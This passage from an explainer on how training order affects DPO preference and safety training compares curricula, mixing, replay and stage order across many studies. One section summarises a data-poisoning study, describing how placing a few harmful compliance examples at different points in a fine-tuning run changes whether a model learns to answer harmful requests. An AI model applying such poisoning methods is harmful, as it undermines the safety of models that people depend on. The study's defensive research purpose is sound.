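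The paper misprints its figures for plain DPO. It gives 75.07 and 62.36 for both orders but with different averages, and these two numbers match only the average for helpfulness first. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with some of the same authors, gives 56.53 and 72.29 for the other order, and these match that order's average.

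| Training | Harmless rate | Helpful win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, harmlessness only | 90.38 | 35.90 | 63.14 |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 38.46 | 77.23 | 57.85 |
| DPO, harmlessness then helpfulness | 56.53 | 72.29 | 64.41 |
| DPO, helpfulness then harmlessness | 75.07 | 62.36 | 68.72 |
| OrthAlign, harmlessness then helpfulness | 88.07 | 71.12 | 79.59 |
| OrthAlign, helpfulness then harmlessness | 92.69 | 61.87 | 77.27 |

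With plain DPO, the harmless rate differs by 18.5 points between the two orders, which is nearly 100 of AdvBench's 520 requests. Unlike the margins on HH-RLHF, this is a large order effect in what the model actually writes. (Another table in *OrthAlign* puts the harmless rate for harmlessness first at 66.53, apparently for the same set-up, which would reduce the gap to 8.5 points.)

Lin and colleagues note that the average score for their own method hardly depends on the order, at 79.59 against 77.27. But putting harmlessness last raised the harmless rate from 88.07 to 92.69 and lowered the helpful win rate from 71.12 to 61.87. Each objective did better when it came last, so keeping the updates in separate directions did not remove the order effect. The order therefore still matters to a developer who cares mainly about refusals.

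OrthAlign also protected the earlier preference only when harmlessness was trained first. Harmlessness training alone raised the harmless rate by 43.65 points. Plain DPO on helpfulness then removed 33.85 of these (23.85 according to the other table), while OrthAlign removed only 2.31. When helpfulness came first, OrthAlign finished at 61.87% on helpfulness and plain DPO at 62.36%, so confining the harmlessness updates did not help preserve it. OrthAlign did improve the harmless rate in that order. Helpfulness may be harder to protect because a model can lose it by refusing more often, which it can learn to do through almost any set of directions. Lin and colleagues mention no repeated runs for this comparison, although they averaged five runs in another experiment.

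That other experiment, which used a different helpfulness dataset, varied the number of permitted directions. The harmless rate fell from 93.80% with 12 directions to 81.34% with 26. With 14 or more directions, helpfulness stayed between 63.59% and 65.79%, so the extra directions made the model less safe without making it more helpful.

Longer sequences of training stages do more damage. When Lin and colleagues trained the Llama model with plain DPO on harmlessness, then helpfulness, then truthfulness, the harmless rate finished at 52.69%, only six points above the starting model. With OrthAlign it finished at 87.30%. If the updates for different preferences had already been perpendicular, and so harmless to each other, separating them further should have changed little, so these gains are evidence against that idea. The evidence is indirect because the models and data differ from those of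 Bhandari and colleagues.

### Why order makes little difference in some sequences

Under ideal conditions, the order in which a model is trained on several preference datasets doesn't affect the final model. Tamine, Sakhi and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Shapley-Based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* for DPO and related methods, when each stage uses the model it starts from as the reference. They needed the result to work out how much each dataset contributes to a model without training on every possible combination of datasets.

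The loss depends on the model only through its log-ratios to the reference. If a stage finds the exact optimum for dataset $i$, it multiplies the probability of each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ by a factor $e^{f_i(x,y)}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The function $f_i$ depends on the dataset and not on the starting model. After a set $S$ of datasets, in any order, the model is

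$$\pi_S(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\sum_{i\in S}f_i(x,y)\Big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model. A sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the order drops out. This is the same additivity that roughly held for the margins of Bhandari and colleagues.

How much of the first stage survives depends heavily on the moving reference. If the second stage kept the original model as its reference, its exact optimum would be $\pi_0e^{f_2}$, rescaled, and would retain nothing from the first dataset. Real training stops long before reaching that optimum, but the calculation suggests that a developer who adds a DPO stage and keeps the old reference risks more forgetting.

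The theorem makes the strong assumption that each dataset determines the best model for every prompt, but real harmlessness and helpfulness datasets cover largely different prompts. How harmlessness training affects answers to ordinary questions therefore depends on how the network generalises, which the theorem does not model. The theorem also assumes that training runs to convergence, whereas real training stops earlier.

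Tamine and colleagues therefore tested how well the result holds in practice. They divided UltraFeedback into nine sources and trained four models, ranging from one with 135 million parameters to Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, on three, six or nine sources in turn. They used three different orders for each set of sources. The main runs used IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the better and worse responses instead of continually widening it. They measured how much more probable each model made the better response on 512 held-out pairs, and averaged the absolute differences between orders. For comparison, they ran one order three times with different seeds.

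In every case, the difference between orders was at most twice the difference between reruns, and DPO on the two smallest models gave similar results. A ratio of one would mean that changing the order of the sources matters no more than changing the seed, but a ratio of two could reflect a real effect. At that ratio, the order of the sources would contribute about 1.7 times as much variation as the seed if the two are independent. The seed normally also shuffles the pairs within each source, so the difference between reruns probably includes some effect of order.

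This result is compatible with the large order effect under plain DPO in *OrthAlign*. All nine sources reward answers that are better in general, much like the two UltraFeedback objectives that helped each other in Bhandari and colleagues' experiments. No source taught the model to refuse at the expense of helpfulness. Tamine and colleagues also used held-out data to choose the best checkpoint from each stage, which limits overtraining on the last source.

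*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) tests the same kind of prediction on objectives that do conflict. One stage taught helpfulness and the other safety, and the finished models were broadly comparable in either order, as the method's theory predicts. Some settings did show gaps, most noticeably one in which safety came first. Conflicting objectives can therefore produce a large order effect, but they don't always do so.

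### Mixing the objectives

The simplest way to protect earlier preferences is to train on both objectives at once, with their pairs shuffled together. Comparing this interleaved order with blocked order on the same pairs tests the effect of order, apart from differences in the reference model and in the learning-rate schedule, which usually restarts with each stage.

Huang and colleagues compared sequential and mixed training on harmlessness pairs from SafeRLHF and helpfulness pairs from HelpSteer2. They built the training pairs from the model's own responses, drawing 16, 32 or 64 per prompt. They don't state the order of the two stages alongside these results.

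| Responses per prompt | Sequential: harmless | Sequential: helpful | Mixed: harmless | Mixed: helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.81% | 39.56% | 99.52% | 54.41% |
| 32 | 97.88% | 34.40% | 99.61% | 53.04% |
| 64 | 97.50% | 46.39% | 99.42% | 54.33% |

Mixing raised helpfulness by 8 to 19 points while barely reducing harmlessness. All three sequential models were less helpful than the model they started from, which scored 50%. With either method, almost every response to a harmful request was safe, so a developer who looked only at the harmless rate would have missed the difference in helpfulness.

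Mixing doesn't always help this much. When Huang and colleagues mixed SafeRLHF with UltraFeedback and used plain DPO, the harmless rate was 56.15% and the helpful win rate 71.05%. Training on harmlessness and then helpfulness gave almost the same figures in the table above, and the reverse order had a better average. The two experiments used different datasets and chose responses differently, so either difference could explain why mixing helped in one and not in the other.

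When sources are compatible, mixing them and training on them in sequence give much the same result. Tamine and colleagues compared the two procedures on their smallest model and found that the results differed 1.2 to 1.43 times as much as those from reruns of the same procedure. Models trained in the two ways picked a different response as the better one on only 1.3% of held-out pairs with three sources and 3.0% with nine.

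A model trained on a shuffled mixture still faces conflicts between its objectives. Huang and colleagues argue that the prompts create much of this conflict. A model can rarely be both safe and helpful when a request is purely harmful, so the safest response is often a bare refusal. They use a language model to rewrite such prompts so that each combines a harmful intent with a legitimate one, and then prefer answers that handle both. In mixed training, this raised the harmless rate to 96.54% and the helpful win rate to 79.13%.

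The rewritten prompts also worked when the model was trained first on helpfulness and then on safety. Huang and colleagues added up to 5,000 of the new pairs to the 10,000 ordinary pairs in the safety stage. The harmless rate stayed above 97%, and helpfulness rose with the number of added pairs, reaching 73%. Adding 5,000 pairs makes the safety stage 50% longer, and producing them takes extra work because the model has to answer several versions of each prompt several times.

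### Replaying old data

When a developer adds an objective to a finished model, mixing everything means training on all the old data again. Replay requires less training because the new stage includes only a sample of the old pairs. In the earlier one-weight example, where A and B pull the weight towards +1 and −1, suppose a long second stage spends a share $p$ of its steps on A and the rest on B. The weight then settles near $2p-1$. The loss on A ends at 2 with no replay and about 1.62 with 10% replay, so a small sample barely helps when two objectives require opposite values of the same weight. With many weights, there may be a setting that satisfies both objectives, and even a small sample can move the model towards it. Replay should therefore work best for preferences that are compatible in principle with the new objective but that the later data no longer reinforces.

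The cost is easy to estimate. Suppose a developer adds ten objectives one after another, with 10,000 pairs each.

| Method | Pairs trained on in total |
|---|---|
| Each new objective alone | 100,000 |
| Each new objective plus 10% of all earlier pairs | 145,000 |
| A full retraining on the mixture each time | 550,000 |

These figures count one pass per training run and exclude the cost of storing old data. A licence or privacy rule may also forbid storing that data.

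Replay can fail outside such simple cases. *Thomson* (2026) reports that, in the continued training of a large model, supervised fine-tuning quickly damaged general ability even with a broad mixture that included replayed general data. DPO was much more robust. The developers dropped the separate supervised stage and added supervised training to the DPO stage where a task required particular output formats or instruction-following. With the two combined, no later preference stage can undo the supervised training, but *Thomson* gives no figures showing how much the combination itself contributed.

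Comparing supervised fine-tuning with DPO can be misleading if the two methods also use different data. *CapTrack* (2026) controls for data composition and training scale, and finds consistent differences in what models forget under each method. Even with these controls, part of the difference may come from the supervision itself, since only preference pairs include rejected responses.

*Selective Generalization*, an online article about improving a model's abilities without losing its alignment, lists several alternatives for developers who can't replay enough data. One penalizes the model when its predictions on alignment data drift from those of the original model. This still requires some old prompts but no preference labels. Another removes from each new gradient the part that lies along the alignment gradient. This method would probably need to average the alignment gradient over many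 batches, because single-batch gradients seem so noisy.

A developer can also avoid the question of order by training a separate adapter for each objective and merging them afterwards, but this loses some performance. In the *OrthAlign* tests on SafeRLHF and UltraFeedback, averaging two adapters gave a harmless rate of 56.32% and a helpful win rate of 63.28%. A method that aligns the adapters before merging them reached 85.50% and 59.70%. This second method preserved most of the harmlessness, but its win rate was more than 17 points below that of helpfulness training alone.

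## Whether a planned order improves preference and safety training

A developer can plan the order of preference pairs instead of shuffling them. This plan, called a curriculum, consists of a difficulty score that ranks the pairs and a schedule that turns the ranking into a sequence of batches. In a direct test on safety data, sorting the pairs from easy to hard lowered the rate of harmful responses by about four percentage points. A fuller method that used the same ranking lowered it by nearly fourteen points, but it also changed how often each pair appeared in training and which reference model DPO used.

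### Curri-DPO and its moving reference

A preference pair may be difficult because the prompt is complicated, the two responses are almost equally good, or the model strongly favours the wrong one. *Enhancing alignment using curriculum learning & ranked preferences* (Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues, 2024) introduced Curri-DPO, which bases difficulty on the gap in quality between the responses. As Kumar and colleagues describe the method, a judge such as GPT-4 ranks four responses to each prompt from best to worst. The best response makes an easy pair with the worst one, a medium pair with the third and a hard pair with the second. Training has one stage for each level of difficulty, and the pairs are shuffled within each stage.

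The model that finishes one stage becomes the reference for the next. This lets the model learn each stage's pairs without relearning what came before. But when the reference changes, every pair's preference margin relative to it drops to zero, so the pair has as much weight in the gradient as it did at the start of training. If $\beta=0.1$ and the margin had grown to 30, that weight is about ten times what it was just before the change. The loss also measures drift from a new starting point in each stage, so the model can end up further from the original. Changing the reference would have these effects even if the developer had sorted the pairs into stages at random instead of by difficulty.

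### How Staged-Competence works

Curri-DPO compares pairs only within a prompt, so an "easy" pair for one prompt can be harder than a "hard" pair for another. Kumar, Smith and Yadav wanted a single ranking for a whole safety dataset. Their method, Staged-Competence, samples one response $\hat y$ to each prompt from the model before alignment. A small encoder then converts this response, the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. The difficulty score is

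$$m=\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y_w})-\cos(e_{\hat y},e_{y_l}),$$

where $e_y$ is the embedding of response $y$. If the model's own response has a cosine of 0.75 with the refusal and 0.35 with the harmful instructions, $m$ is 0.40 and the pair counts as easy. With cosines of 0.30 and 0.80, $m$ is −0.50 and the pair comes much later. Unlike the preference margin, this score depends on a single random response and on an encoder that reads at most 256 tokens. Kumar and colleagues did not test whether a stronger encoder would give a better ranking.

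The method divides the ranked pairs into three equal buckets and trains on the easiest bucket first, changing the reference between buckets as Curri-DPO does. Within a bucket, it draws each batch from a pool that starts with the easiest pairs and grows. At step $t$ of the stage's $T$ steps, the pool contains the easiest fraction

$$c(t)=\sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\frac{t}{T}+c_0^2}$$

of the bucket, with $c_0=0.01$. The formula comes from earlier work on machine translation and adds harder examples at a falling rate. In a bucket of about 2,460 pairs, the pool starts with about 25, fewer than the 32 in a batch. It contains half the bucket after a quarter of the steps and the whole bucket only at the end.

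Kumar and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B from which others had removed the built-in safety training. The preference pairs came from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. Many of the labels were unsuitable for teaching refusals, so the researchers had a language model judge every response and kept only pairs with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one. This left 11.8% of the 92,840 pairs, and about 7,400 of the remaining pairs went into each model's training set. The researchers trained with each method for five epochs, using three seeds.

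On three benchmarks of harmful requests unlike the training prompts, models trained with standard DPO gave harmful responses 23.5% of the time on average, compared with 9.9% for models trained with Staged-Competence. Attempts to get round the Staged-Competence models' refusals also succeeded less often, by 16.5 percentage points on average. Their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 0.9 to 3.0 points, and they still refused almost no harmless requests.

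Accuracy on held-out pairs from the training data rose only slightly, from 88.9% to 90.0% for Llama, from 86.1% to 88.8% for Qwen and from 83.6% to 85.3% for Yi. A developer who compared the methods only on such pairs would therefore miss most of the difference in refusals.

A language model also judged the benchmark responses. On a sample of 200, its labels matched those of human annotators 93% of the time, and 13 of its 14 errors were harmful responses labeled safe. Kumar and colleagues argue that the measured improvement is therefore too small, because standard DPO produces more harmful responses for the judge to miss. That is true if the judge misses a fixed share of harmful responses. But if a fixed share of the responses it labels safe are harmful (13 in 100, as in the sample), the improvement shrinks to about 12 points, which is still substantial.

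The size of the improvement depends heavily on the starting model and the data. When the same researchers started from the original models, with their safety training intact, the models trained with standard DPO gave harmful responses no more than 6.7% of the time on any benchmark, which left little to improve. In another test, they trained on 36,293 pairs from BeaverTails, a larger safety dataset. With the planned order, the rate of harmful responses was 35.3 percentage points lower than with standard DPO for Qwen, but only 6.6 points lower for Llama. These results come from one run of each method per model.

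### How much of the improvement comes from order

The study includes three simpler curricula, which help separate the effect of order from the effects of the other changes. The last two columns show how many points lower each method's average harmful rate was than standard DPO's, in the first and later versions of the paper.

| Method | Order | How often pairs appear | Reference | First version | Later version |
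|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Easy to hard | Equally often | Fixed | 8.1 | 4.2 |
| Sqrt-Competence | Growing pool | Easy pairs more often | Fixed | 4.7 | 9.6 |
| Curri-DPO | Three buckets, shuffled inside | Equally often | Changes twice | 6.9 | 4.5 |
| Staged-Competence | Three buckets, growing pool inside each | Easy pairs in each bucket more often | Changes twice | 16.1 | 13.6 |

The Only Sequential variant differs from standard DPO only in the order of the training pairs. It uses the same pairs the same number of times, with the same fixed reference model. In the later version, it achieved 4.2 of the full method's 13.6 points, or about 31%. The rest came with changes in how often each pair was used and in the reference model.

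The growing pool changes exposure a great deal. Let $d$ be a pair's difficulty rank within its bucket, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. If $s$ is the completed fraction of the stage, the pair enters the pool at about $s=d^2$. From then on, the program is $1/\sqrt{s}$ times as likely to draw it as under uniform sampling. Over the whole stage, its exposure relative to the average is

$$\int_{d^2}^{1}\frac{ds}{\sqrt{s}}=2(1-d).$$

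Over five epochs, the easiest pairs appear about ten times each, middle pairs about five times, and the hardest almost never. The hardest fifth makes up only 4% of the draws, compared with 20% in an ordinary epoch. If each batch is drawn independently from the pool, about a tenth of the pairs never appear. The same calculation applies to Sqrt-Competence, with the whole training set as one bucket. The growing pool therefore leaves out much of the hard data, which could help even if the remaining pairs came in random order.

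To test this, a researcher could give every pair its expected exposure of $2(1-d)$ but draw the pairs in random order throughout. A second control, with three randomly formed buckets and the same two reference updates, would isolate the effect of the moving reference. Kumar and colleagues report neither. They say that the preference margin jumps at the start of each stage because a new level of difficulty supplies a fresh training signal, but changing the reference would strengthen the gradients even if the difficulty stayed the same. Running both controls on three models with three seeds would take about 180–240 GPU-hours, compared with 450–600 for the 45 runs in the main experiments, including evaluation.

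The estimated contribution of order also changed a lot between the two versions of the paper. In the abstract they submitted to ICML, Kumar and colleagues reported improvements of 16% on harmful responses and 20% on adversarial attempts. In the later version, they reported 13.6 and 16.5 points. They used only one seed in the first version and more in the later one, but they also changed the training. The later training sets are smaller, partly because they set aside validation data and removed prompts that also occurred in the test data. They also trained Yi for five epochs per stage instead of four.

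The full method did much better than the simpler methods in both versions, but the ranking of the simpler methods changed. Sorting alone was the best of those three in the first version and the worst in the later one, while the benefit of the growing pool doubled. A reader of the first version could have concluded that order alone produced half of the improvement. The study also didn't test a hard-to-easy order, so it doesn't show that easy pairs need to come first. The anticipatory recovery that Yang and colleagues observed suggests that any fixed sequence repeated in every epoch might have some effect.

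### When the hardest pairs do harm

If the growing pool helps by showing hard pairs less often, leaving them out might work too. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied this on general preference data in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*. They measured difficulty by the gap between the ratings that language models had given the two responses, so a small gap means a hard pair. In UltraFeedback, about half the pairs have a gap of less than one point.

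They first trained a separate Llama-3-8B model with plain DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three difficulty levels. The harder the pairs, the worse the model did on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Training on hard pairs was also slower and produced smaller preference margins. Each model saw different pairs, so this comparison tests the choice of data rather than its order.

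Pang and colleagues then compared easy-to-hard with random order under plain DPO, and easy-to-hard gave better results. With a single epoch, every pair appears once in either order, so this comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of order than a test of the full Staged-Competence method does. However, their baseline models came from another project's public release, so if the random-order model was one of these, its training set-up may also have differed. They also did not repeat the training with other seeds, and their standard errors, which come from AlpacaEval, cover variation between test questions but not between training runs.

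Sorting examples while the learning rate falls can have much the same effect as filtering out the last ones. The training used a cosine schedule, and the hardest 7,387 pairs, which came last, make up about 12% of the data. If one such schedule covered the whole sorted run and fell to zero, those pairs would have received only about 0.3% of the learning rate summed over all steps, so the model would barely have trained on them.

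MixDPO trains on the easier pairs with DPO, then uses supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses of those 7,387 hard pairs. For Llama, it raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval win rate from 9.37% to 14.42%, but it did worse than plain DPO on Arena-Hard, another benchmark. The gain isn't an order effect, because the method changes the loss function for the hard pairs. It suggests that hard pairs contain something useful that DPO doesn't learn well, perhaps because DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response as well as that of the rejected one. The method is sensitive to the cutoff between easy and hard pairs. When half the dataset went to supervised fine-tuning, the win rate fell to 3.80%.

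Discarding hard pairs also gives mixed results. SelectiveDPO, an earlier method that does this, raised Llama's unadjusted win rate from 16.77% to 30.43% but slightly lowered its adjusted win rate. When training started from the instruction-tuned version of Llama, SelectiveDPO scored only 1.12%, compared with 20.25% for plain DPO.

Different difficulty scores can also produce nearly opposite rankings. Pang and colleagues expected pairs with a larger rating gap to have a larger distance between their responses' embeddings, but found a negative correlation. MixDPO's adjusted win rate fell to 8.75% when they ranked the pairs by embedding distance instead of ratings. However, they also used one-tenth the learning rate for that test, so the result is weak evidence about which score is better.

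*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) scores training examples by the complexity of the prompt and by how easy it is to tell the two responses apart. The two scores form a grid, and the curriculum is a path through it. The original version, 2D-Curri-DPO, updates the reference model whenever the trained model's output probabilities have moved far enough from it. Its tests used three seeds and included a curriculum with a fixed reference model.

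| Training | MT-Bench score, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| All pairs together, in random order | 6.91 |
| Curriculum with a fixed reference | 7.40 |
| Curriculum with reference updates | 7.71 |

On these figures, the curriculum contributes 0.49 of the 0.80-point gain and the reference updates the remaining 0.31. Order accounts for a larger share here than in the later results of Kumar and colleagues. But the paper calls some of its sub-scores "hypothesized", so the figures need independent replication before anyone relies on them heavily. The gain is also on MT-Bench, which tests general conversation quality, so it doesn't necessarily mean safer refusals.

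### Null and negative results on reasoning tasks

The clearest evidence against curricula comes from problems whose answers a program can check. In *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026) used arithmetic word problems and puzzles in which each character either always lies or always tells the truth. Because they generated the problems, they could define difficulty exactly, for example by number of inference steps. They trained models of 0.6 to 9 billion parameters with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Every training schedule had the same number of updates, and the tests included harder problems than any in training.

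None of the four curricula, including the hard-to-easy ones, consistently beat uniform random sampling. The table shows results for reinforcement learning on one kind of arithmetic problem. The training problems had up to five steps, and the test problems in the table had eleven or more.

| Model | Before training | Random order | Easy to hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 3% | 27% | 28% |
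| Llama-3.2-3B | 44% | 87% | 87% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20% | 28% | 30% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 69% | 75% | 76% |

Training mattered far more than the schedule. Some of the curricula also considerably changed how often the model saw each difficulty level. On this dataset, the curriculum that gradually added harder levels drew examples from the easiest level about six times as often as from the hardest, yet it brought no consistent benefit. Mordig and colleagues calculated their error bars by resampling the test questions, so the study doesn't measure how much results would vary if training were repeated. A small advantage could have gone undetected, but one as large as Staged-Competence's should have been visible.

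Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, found that ordering problems from easy to hard worked worse than mixing them. They pretrained a small model of 107 million parameters on simple artificial stories about people and objects, then trained it with reinforcement learning on harder ones. Every schedule had the same training budget and the same target range of problems. Mixing all the difficulty levels worked best, three blocks from easy to hard came second, and six blocks came last. The ranking was the same for both kinds of reasoning and both ways of measuring difficulty. The blocks helped on the hardest problems, but the model lost ability elsewhere.

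They attribute the loss to forgetting at each change of block and to the training the model then spends adapting to new problems. The first explanation fits the earlier one-weight example, where training in blocks nearly overwrote what came first. The result may not carry over directly to DPO, because in reinforcement learning the model trains on answers it wrote itself, so changing the order of the problems also changes the training text.

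### The case for each order

Easy pairs have clear labels and tend to give consistent gradients, so starting with them can steady the start of a run. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis conclude from the wider literature that curricula can stabilize early training and reduce variation between seeds. A steadier run is useful even if the best result doesn't improve. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis* (2026), a language model learned in five steps to write neural network designs. At its best epoch, a random order of the steps mostly matched the curriculum's score, with one clear loss (0.258 against 0.322) and one clear win (0.387 against 0.322), but its results varied much more from epoch to epoch. The experiment tried only one random order, which may have been unusually unstable.

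One argument for random order is that it may reduce forgetting. An easy-to-hard sequence is a form of blocked order, and it can partly group examples by subject too, because difficulty often varies with subject. If most pairs about violence are easy for a model and most pairs about fraud are hard, the model will train mostly on violence first and fraud last, and it might forget some of what it learned about violence. Shuffling spreads both subjects through the run and doesn't need a difficulty score, which might be wrong.

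Mistakes in the data make sorting riskier. If the chosen and rejected responses in a pair have been swapped, the pair looks hard to a model that already behaves well, so an easy-to-hard curriculum places it near the end. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) reports a similar problem in pretraining, where ranking texts by how unpredictable they were to a model put noisy, low-quality text last, and this could hinder the final part of training. A falling learning rate limits the damage, but it also weakens the effect of the correctly labelled hard pairs that the curriculum puts last on purpose.

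One compromise is to plan only the beginning of the run. In *Beyond Random Sampling*, the most reliable approach was an easy-to-hard curriculum followed by random sampling. It reached the same performance with 18–45% fewer steps and improved the final results by up to 3.5%. With safety data, training would start with a short series of clear refusals and then shuffle all the remaining pairs, so that it doesn't end on a block of the hardest and most doubtful ones. In a fair test, each pair would appear as often as in an ordinary shuffled run, and the reference model would stay fixed.

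## Whether early or late examples have more influence

There is a simple argument that the last examples in a run should have the most influence. Later updates interfere with what the model learned from earlier examples, and a single-epoch run never repeats those examples to restore what was lost. In the one-weight example with blocked order, the last examples did have the most influence. In the two-stage DPO runs of Bhandari and colleagues, six of eight objectives finished with a higher margin when they came last.

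Later examples don't necessarily have more influence than earlier ones. Training on later examples can strengthen an earlier preference as well as weaken it, and in a shuffled run, similar pairs keep arriving and can restore a preference even though the original pair never returns. Late examples can also have little effect if earlier training has made a behaviour harder to learn, because the model then learns less from them than it would have at the start of the run.

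### Bad examples at the start and at the end

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested both early and late placement in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, a study of data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a training set. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for one epoch on mostly ordinary instructions, plus a few harmful examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests and an equal number of refusals. In some runs they shuffled all the data, and in others they put the harmful examples and the refusals together at the start or at the end.

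Twenty bad examples were enough to change the model's behaviour when they came first, but not when they came last. With 100 or more, placing them last was very effective at changing its behaviour. It took more bad examples at the end to change the model in runs of 10,000 examples than in runs of 1,000, because more ordinary training came before them.

Souly and colleagues found that twenty bad examples had more effect at the start of training than at the end, so recency isn't the only factor. The two runs used the same data and differed only in whether the ordinary training came before or after the bad examples. The researchers infer that ordinary training made the behaviour harder to learn, but did not completely remove it from a model that had already learned it. When they kept training on clean data after the bad examples, however, the effect fell to nearly zero after 100,000 clean examples,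 however many bad ones the model had seen.

Earlier training makes a model resist new behaviour, while later training erodes what the model learned earlier. Which effect is stronger depends on the amount of each kind of training. Early examples may outweigh late ones only in narrow circumstances. A caption to the same results describes early placement as "mostly ineffective", and shuffling the bad examples through the run worked better than putting them all at the start or all at the end.

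Souly and colleagues say they have no good explanation for the resistance, but suggest that ordinary fine-tuning somehow moves the model's parameters to where the behaviour is harder to learn. The optimizer may also contribute. In batches of 32, twenty bad examples and their twenty refusals span only two updates. If the runs used AdamW with its usual momentum, the last two gradients would get only 0.10 and 0.19 times the usual weight, while the first gradient of the run would get about three times the usual weight. A hundred bad examples at the end, with their refusals, would span six or seven updates, and those gradients together would get about twice the usual weight of a single gradient.

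Momentum can't explain why more ordinary training beforehand raised the number of bad examples needed, because the momentum buffer retains gradients for too few updates. One test that takes little compute is to run thirty ordinary updates after the bad examples, so that the momentum they left in the buffer is applied to the weights. If twenty late bad examples then changed the model's preferences, momentum was the main obstacle.

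A falling learning rate can also remove the extra influence of late examples. When Souly and colleagues decreased the rate linearly, as Olmo's recipe does after warmup, instead of holding it constant, bad examples at the end of training had little effect.

How quickly later data overwrites a behaviour depends on what that data teaches. In a separate test of a different unwanted behaviour in GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 examples that taught the opposite were enough to weaken it greatly. That is far fewer than the 100,000 ordinary examples in the Llama runs. The comparison is rough because the models and behaviours differ, but the interference formula predicts that directly contradictory examples weaken a behaviour more than unrelated ones.

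Souly and colleagues found no sign that more pretraining makes a model more resistant to bad data. They took copies of Pythia-6.9B from about a quarter, half and 99% of the way through pretraining and trained each on bad data at the same low learning rate. Each copy learned the unwanted behaviour after about four batches. But each batch contained 1,024 sequences, so the test could easily have missed resistance that appears only when there are a few dozen bad examples.

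### When safety data enters pretraining

A developer who wants refusals to last could introduce safety data before fine-tuning. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. Three models saw only safe text until the safety data was introduced, after 0%, 20% or 60% of the tokens. This data consisted of harmful passages rewritten to explain the danger, and harmful requests paired with refusals. A fourth model saw only safe text throughout.

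With ordinary sampling, the 20% and 60% starts produced the safest models, straight after pretraining and after instruction tuning. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe after pretraining. After a further round of fine-tuning on harmless mathematics, which can weaken refusals, a start at about 20% worked best. The ranking changed when Sam and colleagues used a safety-focused decoding method. They had put a warning tag in harmful training text, and the method drops any continuation after which the model gives the tag a high probability. With this method, starting at 0% was generally best, probably because the model had the most training in predicting the tag. The later starts still held up better against adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text optimised to make a model comply.

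All three of these runs end with the same kind of safety data, so if the last data alone determined the result, the starting point should hardly matter. Sam and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for others to test, that a model with settled general knowledge can connect safety to that knowledge, while a model that gets safety data too early may learn shallow rules.

An earlier start also means more safety data in total. Sam and colleagues reply that the models with more of it were not consistently safer. That rules out more always being better, but there could still be a best amount that the 20% and 60% starts happen to fall near. A researcher could isolate timing by giving every run the same number of safety tokens and changing only when they appear. Some runs should also stop the safety data early, because no published run shows whether early safety training survives without later reinforcement.

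Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) came closer to holding the amount constant in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, though with much smaller networks. They invented a language of short personal profiles with rules, such as that anyone called Bob must be a builder. In the balanced order, the share of sentences that broke a rule stayed at 40% throughout pretraining. In the imbalanced order, it rose from 5% to 80%, averaging 42.5%. They pretrained 20 networks in each order, then fine-tuned them all on valid sentences only.

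During pretraining, the networks' output resembled their most recent training data. Under the imbalanced order, which began with mostly valid sentences, the networks broke the rules more often as the share of bad data rose. After fine-tuning, networks from both groups almost never broke a rule when generating text freely. But when a prompt tested a rule directly, the networks trained in the imbalanced order gave rule-breaking answers less probability than the other group did, even though their last pretraining data had been the worst. Early data therefore affected how well fine-tuning corrected the networks.

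Another experiment by Bruijns and colleagues suggests a mechanism. Two-layer networks learned to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples in the prompt. The researchers then trained each network to refuse one of the two tasks. Networks that had learned both tasks together also began refusing the other task, but networks that had started mostly with one task rarely did. Those networks had learned the tasks in partly separate circuits. Disabling their second attention layer cut accuracy on one task to 2% and left the other at 99%. In the networks that had learned both tasks together, it cut accuracy to 52% and 43%.

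The groups in the copying experiment differed in more than order. In one group, the share of the favoured task fell from 90% to 50%, so those networks saw it about 70% of the time overall, compared with 50% in the balanced group. Only 22 of the 100 balanced networks learned both tasks well enough to be included in the comparison, while all 100 of the others did.

Results from pretraining only partly carry over to preference training. Pretraining builds a model's internal representations from random weights, so the order of the data can influence which circuits form. A DPO run starts with those circuits and uses a tiny learning rate, so it probably changes which circuits the model uses more than it changes how they work. Starting at 20% of pretraining therefore has no obvious counterpart in a run of 2,031 updates. The more general idea that earlier training affects how easily a model learns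 from later examples has better support, because Souly and colleagues saw this in fine-tuning. Bruijns and colleagues say it is unclear how far the effects they found extend to larger models.

### The same examples in different company

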